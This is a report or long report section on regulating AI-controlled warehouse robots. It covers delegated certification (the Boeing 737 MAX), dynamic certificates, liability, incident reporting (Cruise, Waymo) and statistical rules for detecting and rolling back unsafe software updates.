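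| Authority's delegates inside the maker | Maker | Know the design and owe a duty to the authority | Their employer controls their careers |

Under European machinery law, the maker of the example robot may judge its own machine unless a learned component performs a safety function. A paid outsider is more independent, but payment can still affect what it looks for. A notified body can also miss deliberate fraud. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French firm that for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from auditors.

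A state authority is the most clearly independent judge, but it lacks specialists. Delegating the assessment to the maker's own engineers seems an efficient way to fill that gap. American aviation has relied heavily on such delegation, so the 737 MAX is the best evidence of how it can fail.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA authorises companies such as Boeing to choose employees who check designs and find them compliant on the agency's behalf. It eventually delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, including the safety assessment of the flight controls. These controls contained new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

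MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. The first version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds and made its largest single movement about four times as big. The software relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

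Boeing gave MCAS a hazard rating low enough to avoid more complex safety assessments, according to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, as described in Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing later changed the system without pointing out the changes to the FAA's certification engineers. The FAA then let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and the official who approved this did not know that the system had changed. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that it had become more powerful, but the agency's offices had not shared what they knew.

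In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots counteracted the software more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had survived the same fault the day before because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. In March 2019 another faulty reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

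The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing's delegates were not adequately independent. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, is harsher and accuses the FAA of regulatory capture. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

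Delegation was only part of the problem, since FAA employees themselves approved the change to the manuals. A state authority whose own staff did every check could still miss a hazard if the company did not mention it or one office did not tell another.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must review a company's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on new safety-critical features. It also approves each delegate individually, and the law penalises managers who interfere with delegates' work. The Act created an expert panel, which reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against delegates. Two of the inspector general's 14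 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule for changed aircraft.

A robot authority that uses delegates should copy the disclosure rule first. A new version of a vision-language-action (VLA) model can change what a robot does on its own, much as Boeing's revisions to MCAS changed what that flight-control software did without a pilot's command. The maker should report every such change to one named assessor, who then decides whether the old hazard ratings still apply.

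### What two laboratories have judged

Agility Robotics has cited a nationally recognised testing laboratory's approval of its robot Digit as evidence that humanoids are ready for work. The company concedes in *Digit passes OSHA-recognized safety field inspection at ecommerce customer fulfillment site* that such evaluations are site-specific. The approval is useful evidence about electric shock and mechanical hazards at one customer's site, but a different layout or task would need a new evaluation.

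OSHA recognises the laboratory but did not approve Digit, so the same article overstates the robot's status by calling it "regulatory-approved". The evaluation also did not clear Digit to work without barriers. Agility's chief executive has acknowledged that all humanoids still need them, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*.

NVIDIA's inspection laboratory for its Halos safety system has a different limitation. On 22 June 2026 the American accreditation board ANAB announced that it had accredited the laboratory to ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) describes this as ANAB's first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI. NVIDIA says the laboratory mainly verifies that customers have correctly integrated Halos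 elements into their products. NVIDIA's own experts inspect the documents, and customers can use the resulting report as evidence when they apply to an outside certifier.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 defines three types of inspection body:

- Type A is independent of everyone who designs, makes, supplies, buys, uses or maintains the items it inspects.
- Type B is a separate part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation.
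- Type C may belong to a company that designs or supplies the items, and may also serve outside customers. It must separate the two roles so that nobody inspects their own work.

The laboratory falls under type C, although ANSI's announcement does not include its type. NVIDIA supplies the Halos elements, which rules out type A, and it inspects for other companies, which rules out type B.

A type C body can still be competent and fair. NVIDIA's engineers may be the most likely to notice that a customer has connected a Halos component wrongly, but they have less reason to conclude that the component itself is unsuitable. A certifier should accept their report as evidence of correct integration and have someone else assess the rest of the robot.

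### Mandatory certification and its delays

Governments could require outside approval for every robot of this kind. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, propose that national bodies should require such robots to pass safety evaluations and obtain certification before public use. The requirements would depend on the risk, so a children's toy would face different tests from a driverless limousine. A national laboratory or private assessors could do the checking. The best argument for this is that bystanders have not agreed to the risk. A warehouse picker cannot inspect a robot's safety case before walking past it, so someone with the power to refuse approval should read it first.

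The practical objection is that nobody has finished the tests. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that few suitable benchmarks exist and consider it unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories to evaluate these robots. The main standard for walking robots is still in draft, so an authority that began now would have to write many of its own criteria.

Requiring approval also causes delays, especially when there are too few assessors. In 2023 the European Union postponed deadlines under its new medical-device rules by several years, partly because notified bodies could not process all the applications in time. The 737 MAX took about five years to certify, even though it was a new version of an existing aircraft and Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. Zoox waited nearly a year for its exemption. For the example robot, producing the test file described earlier would take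 about seven months if the maker did the laboratory tests and the site trial one after the other, not counting the assessor's review.

Delaying approval can also injure people, because workers keep straining their backs on lifting that robots could do. But approving a dangerous design can do far more harm than waiting. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, the FAA grounded the model for 20 months, and Boeing lost roughly $20 billion.

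### Certificates that grow with the evidence

*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2025) proposes "dynamic certification", a framework that would adapt as AI systems change. For the example robot, the certificate could follow the staged rollout described earlier, starting with a few robots in one warehouse. This suits a robot whose maker retrains its VLA every few months, and for which much of the evidence about rare injuries can come only from use.

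The idea resembles a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies use a new technology under supervision and with some protection from enforcement. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) describes both sandboxes and licensing as precautionary forms of regulation.

However, the people in the first warehouse face the robot when its safety case is weakest. Authorities may also find it hard to withdraw a certificate once customers depend on the robots. The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. A dynamic certificate should therefore expire automatically unless the maker supplies the promised evidence, so that the authority can stop the robots without having to prove they are dangerous.

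### The case for voluntary standards

In *Safeguarding America's Humanoid Future*, Agility Robotics calls for federal policy to prioritize voluntary standards "rather than prescriptive regulation", and cites Digit's laboratory approval in the same passage. In testimony to the US Senate, the company argued that starting in controlled workplaces had allowed it and Boston Dynamics to develop responsible standards, and that the industry owed the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

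The argument should be taken seriously because a law written too early could require the wrong design. For example, a rule that every emergency stop must cut the power would make walking robots more dangerous. Staff from Agility and Boston Dynamics help lead the American delegation working on ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*.

But a voluntary standard has the least effect on the companies that most need it, because a maker short of money can ignore it and sell at a lower price, at least until a customer or insurer objects. The companies writing the standard also benefit commercially from requirements that their own robots already meet. A government could use the companies' technical knowledge by letting committees write the test methods while an authority decides how much risk is acceptable.

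### Leaving it to liability

A government could also let companies sell robots without prior approval and make them pay for any harm. The maker usually knows the robot's faults before anyone else does, and liability gives it a reason to fix them without waiting for a regulator's rule. Perlo and colleagues want clearer rules on who is responsible. They point to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which creates a legal entity responsible for a car while it drives itself. They also warn that relying heavily on product liability could discourage useful robots while courts work out how old laws apply.

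The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound. A maker can be liable for a defect caused by an update it controls or by the lack of a safety update. These rules would help an injured picker who could not explain how a vision-language-action (VLA) model had chosen a movement.

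Liability deters makers most when their robots are very dangerous. Suppose each serious injury costs the maker €2 million. At the ceiling of 10⁻⁷ an hour, the example fleet would cause 0.2 serious injuries a year, costing the maker €800 per robot. At a hundred times the ceiling, the cost would be €80,000 per robot, enough to ruin the business. But at three times the ceiling it would be only €2,400, and a maker might reasonably prefer paying that to slowing every robot down. A start-up could also go bankrupt before paying, unless the law requires insurance.

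Under the directive, a court presumes that a robot was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Failing to meet a purely voluntary standard does not trigger that presumption.

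## Monitoring, recalling and updating robots in service

A liability claim starts after somebody has been hurt, and it settles who pays for that injury. Protecting other people requires noticing that the injury belongs to a pattern and then changing every robot with the same fault. In-service monitoring means collecting safety data from products after approval and acting on that data. The example robot badly needs it, because the maker will probably retrain the VLA long before the fleet has run enough hours to confirm the robot's injury ceiling.

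### How aviation learns from failures

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until each had been inspected. The FAA could act that fast because aviation already had a system for reporting failures, investigating them and ordering repairs.

Aviation's system starts with mandatory reports. In the EU, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, and their employer has another 72 hours to pass the report to the authority. The list includes many events that hurt nobody, such as near collisions. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days. In the United States, the holder of a type certificate must report certain failures within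 24 hours of establishing that they happened.

People are less willing to report their own mistakes if they could lose their licence for it. Since 1976 NASA has therefore run a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the person reported within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA is well placed to run the scheme because it has no power to punish pilots. A similar scheme could help warehouses, since a worker who shoved a robot may be the only person who knows why it fell.

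After an accident, an independent body investigates. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither writes aviation rules nor approves aircraft. Under international rules, it investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the Alaska Airlines case, it found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. An independent investigator can also criticise the regulator. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB told the FAA that the assumptions about pilots' reactions in Boeing's safety assessments needed review.

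The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can make them compulsory through an airworthiness directive, which describes the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the required work and the deadline. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft in breach of the directive, and authorities in other countries usually adopt it. However, a directive issued quickly can still fail to address the cause. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the 737 MAX flight manual but not to the flight-control software, and a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

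### How car regulators find and fix faults

American companies must report automated-vehicle crashes under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user is struck. For fully automated systems, the five-day limit also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including an unverified news report. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report if they meet certain damage criteria. A company that reports late or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day.

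Companies used to have one day to report the worst crashes under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025). The order still does not cover near misses. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives the extra burden on companies as one reason, and describes the order as an early-warning mechanism. Even basic facts in the reports have needed correction. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash-data page that, under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones and vice versa.

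If reports suggest a fault, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to a more detailed engineering analysis. Either may lead to a recall. Most recalls are voluntary in that the maker files them before NHTSA orders it to. But once a maker decides that its product has a safety defect, the law requires it to notify NHTSA and provide a remedy. For an automated car, the remedy is often a software update sent over the air.

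Under the UN's approach, which Regulation 185 will apply to automated driving, manufacturers report serious occurrences quickly and also send regular summaries of how the fleet performs. The approval authority can compare these reports with the safety case it approved. NHTSA usually has no approved safety case for comparison, because American law does not require one.

### What Cruise left out

These reports come from the company under investigation, which can omit the most important fact. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

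More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met officials the next day, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff at the meetings did not mention it. They intended to show it in a video instead, but internet problems interrupted the playback. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. It recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, then admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

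Another driver started the accident, but Cruise's concealment raised the question of whether anyone could believe the company. After any serious event involving a robot, the authority should receive the original recording along with the maker's account. The maker could still tamper with the recording, but that would be harder than omitting twenty feet of movement from a written account.

### Waymo's school buses

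American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August.

The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, that feature could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and prompt it to move, which it had not done before. A robot maker could meet the same problem if it retrained a VLA to predict people's movements better and the robot then moved out of one person's way and into another person.

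| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | First known event, found through Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an early fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to recall 3,067 vehicles |

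Waymo finished installing the new software on every affected car eight weeks after the first known event, before it decided on a recall. The recall was still useful because it put on public record a claim that NHTSA could check.

That claim soon looked doubtful. Waymo declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Austin's school district then recorded another violation after the fix (CBS News, *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

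The immediate cause was different on 12 January, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, and no crash occurred. Fixing the car's predictions could not have corrected the assistant's answer, so robot makers that use remote staff have to monitor those staff as part of the system.

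In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents had happened after the company said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars have encountered since then.

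Waymo reported no collisions from the original fault, so the crash-reporting order would not have revealed it. Cameras on the buses, police citations and complaints from schools did much to reveal it. A warehouse robot has fewer outside witnesses, so an authority that collected only injury reports would miss most of the useful warnings.

### A pause, a fix and a ban

A company can act before it has a permanent fix, as Waymo did when its cars had problems with flooded roads and motorway construction zones. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road. The company tightened its weather and map restrictions across the fleet that day and began a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). After a robot falls, its maker could similarly restore a 4.4 m separation from people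 while engineers look for the cause.

Construction zones have been harder. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June after at least 13 incidents, Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports. The cars may have either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to the recall notice described in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026).

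Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The California DMV banned the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended freeway service in its other markets. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

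*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. No collisions or injuries were reported from these events.

California could act within a week because Waymo needs a state permit. The ban still let its cars use ordinary streets, where this hazard was less relevant. A warehouse robot needs no such permit, so stopping a fleet would mostly depend on the maker and the owner. A robot approval should let the authority withdraw permission for one task, place or software version without stopping every robot.

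Regulators also need to see patterns across companies. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers in writing that driverless cars were repeatedly interfering with police and other first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The same month, the US transport secretary asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. A shared database would be at least as useful for robots, because several makers may buy the same VLA and build on it.

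### What robots have instead

A maker that sells a robot in the EU must immediately inform national authorities if it believes the robot poses a risk to health or safety, and must correct, withdraw or recall it where necessary. Authorities can also order these steps. For a home robot, consumer law also requires the maker to report accidents that cause death or serious harm. The AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, normally 15 days, or 10 after a death. But since the Omnibus, the Act's high-risk duties no longer bind machine makers directly.

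Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in them, but there is no equally definite deadline for reporting that a warehouse robot fell next to a picker.

In the United States, employers must report a workplace death to OSHA within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24. They describe the event briefly, and OSHA does not specifically ask for a robot's model or software version. If two warehouses in different states each report a worker's broken leg, nobody may notice that the robots involved had both received the same software update the week before.

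Larry Layne, at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched American records of deaths at work from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 that involved robots. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78% of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

A later study by Nathan Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. The stationary robots mainly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while the mobile ones mainly broke legs and feet. The reports leave out injuries that did not need hospital admission and those in states that run their own safety programmes. Perlo and colleagues cite several recent reports that industrial injuries increased after the introduction of AI-controlled robots.

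Lawsuits add isolated accounts. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns, including a warning to executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said that it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. These claims are one side's account and cannot serve as injury data, but they do show why engineers, like pilots, need a confidential way to report concerns to someone outside the company.

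All these sources lack exposure figures. Layne's 41 deaths amount to 1.6 a year, but nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots. Exposure figures can reverse the conclusion drawn from a count alone. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in one year as the company added cars, while its overall crash rate per million miles was falling. Robotaxi mileage is at least partly public. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, of which 4.192 million were driverless.

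Humanoid makers publish nothing as complete. An authority would need robot-hours for each model and software version, the hours robots spent with a person within reach, and the number of times robots and people approached each other. It would also need to know what the robots were doing, since an hour carrying totes through a busy aisle is more dangerous than an hour on a charger.

### Why injury counts react too slowly

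Even perfect injury reports would reveal a bad update slowly. Suppose the example fleet expects two serious injuries a year, ten times the proposed ceiling. If injuries happen independently and the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k in a year is:

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose an update triples the rate, so that m rises from 2 to 6. The maker has to choose how many injuries in a year should trigger an investigation.

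| Act when the year's injuries reach | False alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of catching the tripled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 94% |
| 4 | 14% | 85% |
| 5 | 5% | 71% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 55% |

A maker who acts at six events would rarely raise a false alarm but would miss the tripled rate almost half the time. Acting at three would catch it in most years but would also raise a false alarm about every third year. Either way, the fleet would injure an average of four extra people during the year.

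This problem is worse for safer robots. At the ceiling, the fleet expects only 0.2 serious injuries a year. A rule that acts on the second injury in a year would raise a false alarm in 1.8% of years, but if the injury rate tripled, it would detect the change in only 12% of years. These figures cover detection from the injury count alone, and the maker should still investigate every serious injury.

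Precursors such as near misses give an earlier signal than injuries. If the fleet has two injuries a year, as before, and some kind of near miss is 100 times as common, it would record about 7.7 of these near misses a fortnight, or 23 if the update triples the rate. A rule that triggers action at 19 or more in a fortnight would raise a false alarm in about 1% of years. It would catch the tripled rate in the first fortnight 83% of the time and within four weeks 97% of the time.

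Precursor counts can track injury risk only if the ratio of precursors to injuries stays the same, and an update can change that ratio. If the new software fails to notice crouching people, the robot will injure more of them while making fewer protective stops, which would look like an improvement. An update that makes the robot more cautious can increase the number of stops, so the robot looks more dangerous when it is actually safer.

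After an update, the maker should watch several measures, including some that do not depend on the component it has changed. Motion sensors can count stumbles without relying on the vision-language-action (VLA) model. A laser scanner can detect some of the people a camera network has missed. Staff can report odd movements that trigger no sensor. If protective stops fall by half after an update, the maker should investigate the fall as seriously as it would a rise.

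Before anything goes wrong, the maker can check whether a robot's surroundings still resemble its training data. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends such drift monitoring for aircraft, covering both a model's inputs and its outputs, but concludes that practical guidance for the operating phase remains vague. In a warehouse, a change from blue totes to transparent ones might cause drift. A drift alarm cannot prove that the robot is unsafe, but it gives the maker a reason to test the robot with the new totes before an accident.

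### When an update needs new approval

A maker who finds a fault wants to send out a repair quickly, and a regulator wants to know whether the repaired robot is still the one it approved. EU machinery law deals with part of this through the idea of a substantial modification. A physical or digital change made after the sale counts as one if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
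- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes extra protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment for the affected machinery.

Suppose a warehouse hires a software company to retrain the VLA so that the robot can lift totes above head height, which the maker never planned. If the robot then needs extra protection against falling over, the modification is probably substantial and the software company becomes the legal manufacturer. If the retraining instead only makes the robot walk closer to people, and the owner can deal with the added risk by training staff, the third condition may not apply. The change could then go into service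 without a new assessment even though it increases the risk.

The maker's own planned retraining also falls outside the definition, but each robot it sells with the new version must still meet the law. If a notified body has carried out a type examination of a learned safety component, the maker must also tell that body about changes that could affect conformity and obtain approval for them.

Aviation rules classify changes by their effect. A minor change has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that matter for airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs fuller approval. In Europe, an approved design organisation can usually approve minor changes itself. Changing the code of the most critical software normally counts as major, even if engineers edit only a few lines. If a change is so extensive that it requires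 a substantially complete new investigation, the maker must apply for a new type certificate.

UN Regulation 156 applies a similar test to software updates for cars. The maker needs an audited system for managing updates and must check each one for effects on approved functions before releasing it. If an update affects the approval, the maker must go back to the authority. Identification numbers link the approved functions to the software that performs them. The car must have enough power to complete an update. If the installation fails, the car must restore the old version or enter a safe state. This last rule matters even more for a walking robot, which could fall if its balance software stopped halfway through an installation.

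UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires the maker to have an audited system for finding risks, detecting attacks and responding to them, and to report to the authority at least once a year. Robots controlled by learned models need this because attackers can tamper with their cameras, training data or instructions. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes these attacks. The update system is an even more valuable target, since one false update could reach all 500 robots.

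Neither UN regulation applies to a warehouse robot, but a maker could combine them with aviation's categories. Deciding what counts as a small change to a VLA is the hard part. Retraining may alter billions of weights and barely affect the robot's behaviour, while a slight change to its predictions can have an effect like the one at Waymo's school buses. The maker should therefore classify an update by which protections depend on the changed part.

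| Change to the example robot | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Security repair that leaves the learned models unchanged | Minor; maker releases it after checking the safety functions |
| VLA retrained for the same tasks, with the safety controller unchanged | Minor if the tests and the safety case still hold; assessor receives the results before release |
| New walking controller | Major; repeat the balance, fall and sitting tests |
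| Retrained person detector that performs a safety function | Major; outside assessor approves it before release |
| New task, such as lifting above head height | Major; new hazard analysis and task tests |
| Move from a closed warehouse to a home | New approval |

The second row applies only if the safety controller covers the hazards of those tasks. If preventing an injury depends on the VLA alone, retraining it is a major change. The maker should not classify updates alone, because treating an update as minor saves it months. The named assessor who receives every change to the VLA should be able to overrule the maker's classification.

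### Releasing an update and taking it back

An update can be released in stages, as the first robots were, but a small trial provides less evidence of a bad version. In the earlier example, the whole fleet of 500 had 200 near misses a year. Fifty robots would normally record about three in eight weeks, or nine if the update tripled the rate. Stopping the release at eight near misses would wrongly halt 1.4% of updates that left the rate unchanged and catch 70% of those that tripled it. At the tripled rate, the 50 robots would be expected to cause 0.09 serious injuries in those eight weeks, compared with 0.9 if all 500 had received the update.

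The following procedure uses these figures. It assumes that the update has passed the classification step and any outside approval it needs.

1. The maker freezes the new version and repeats the relevant laboratory tests with hidden scenes. It also replays saved near misses from the fleet, including any that the old version handled well.
2. For two weeks the new version runs in the background on robots that the old version still controls. Engineers examine disagreements between them. This finds some errors cheaply, but cannot show how the new version would deal with the results of its own movements.
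3. Five robots use the new version for two weeks in one warehouse, with people at least 4.4 m away and a supervisor holding a pendant that makes the robot sit.
4. Fifty robots use it for eight weeks under the approved working conditions. Similar robots at the same sites keep the old version, so that a busy season or a wet floor affects both groups. The maker fixes the stopping rule beforehand.
5. The rest of the fleet receives the update in batches. The maker then checks the counts every fortnight and reports the results, with robot-hours for each version, to the authority.
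6. Any serious injury, fall within reach of somebody or failure to stop for a person triggers a pause. Robots with that version finish their movement safely, put down their loads and sit away from exits. A safety manager who does not answer to the sales department can order a pause without permission.
7. If the old version is safe to use, the robots return to it. Each robot stores a signed copy and installs it only while sitting on its charger. If the old version has a serious security flaw or shares the fault, the robots stay paused or work under tighter limits.
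8. Before the robots resume normal work, the maker reproduces the fault, tests the repair in at least 299 varied encounters of the same kind and gives the results to the assessor. The repaired version then goes through the stages again.

The first robots would reach full service about twelve weeks after background testing began. If the maker retrains twice a year, that leaves roughly fourteen weeks before the next version. A maker who finds that too slow can release less often or collect data on precursors that occur more frequently. Urgent safety repairs may need a shorter process, but the robots should work under tighter limits until the maker has collected the usual evidence.

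The maker also has to test the rollback before it needs one. It could pick 59 robots at random, restore the old software version and check that each restarts with the right safety limits. Even if all 59 succeed, the rollback could still fail on about 5% of the fleet. Someone would then have to find and secure those 25 machines by hand, so every site needs a current list of its robots and the software each runs.
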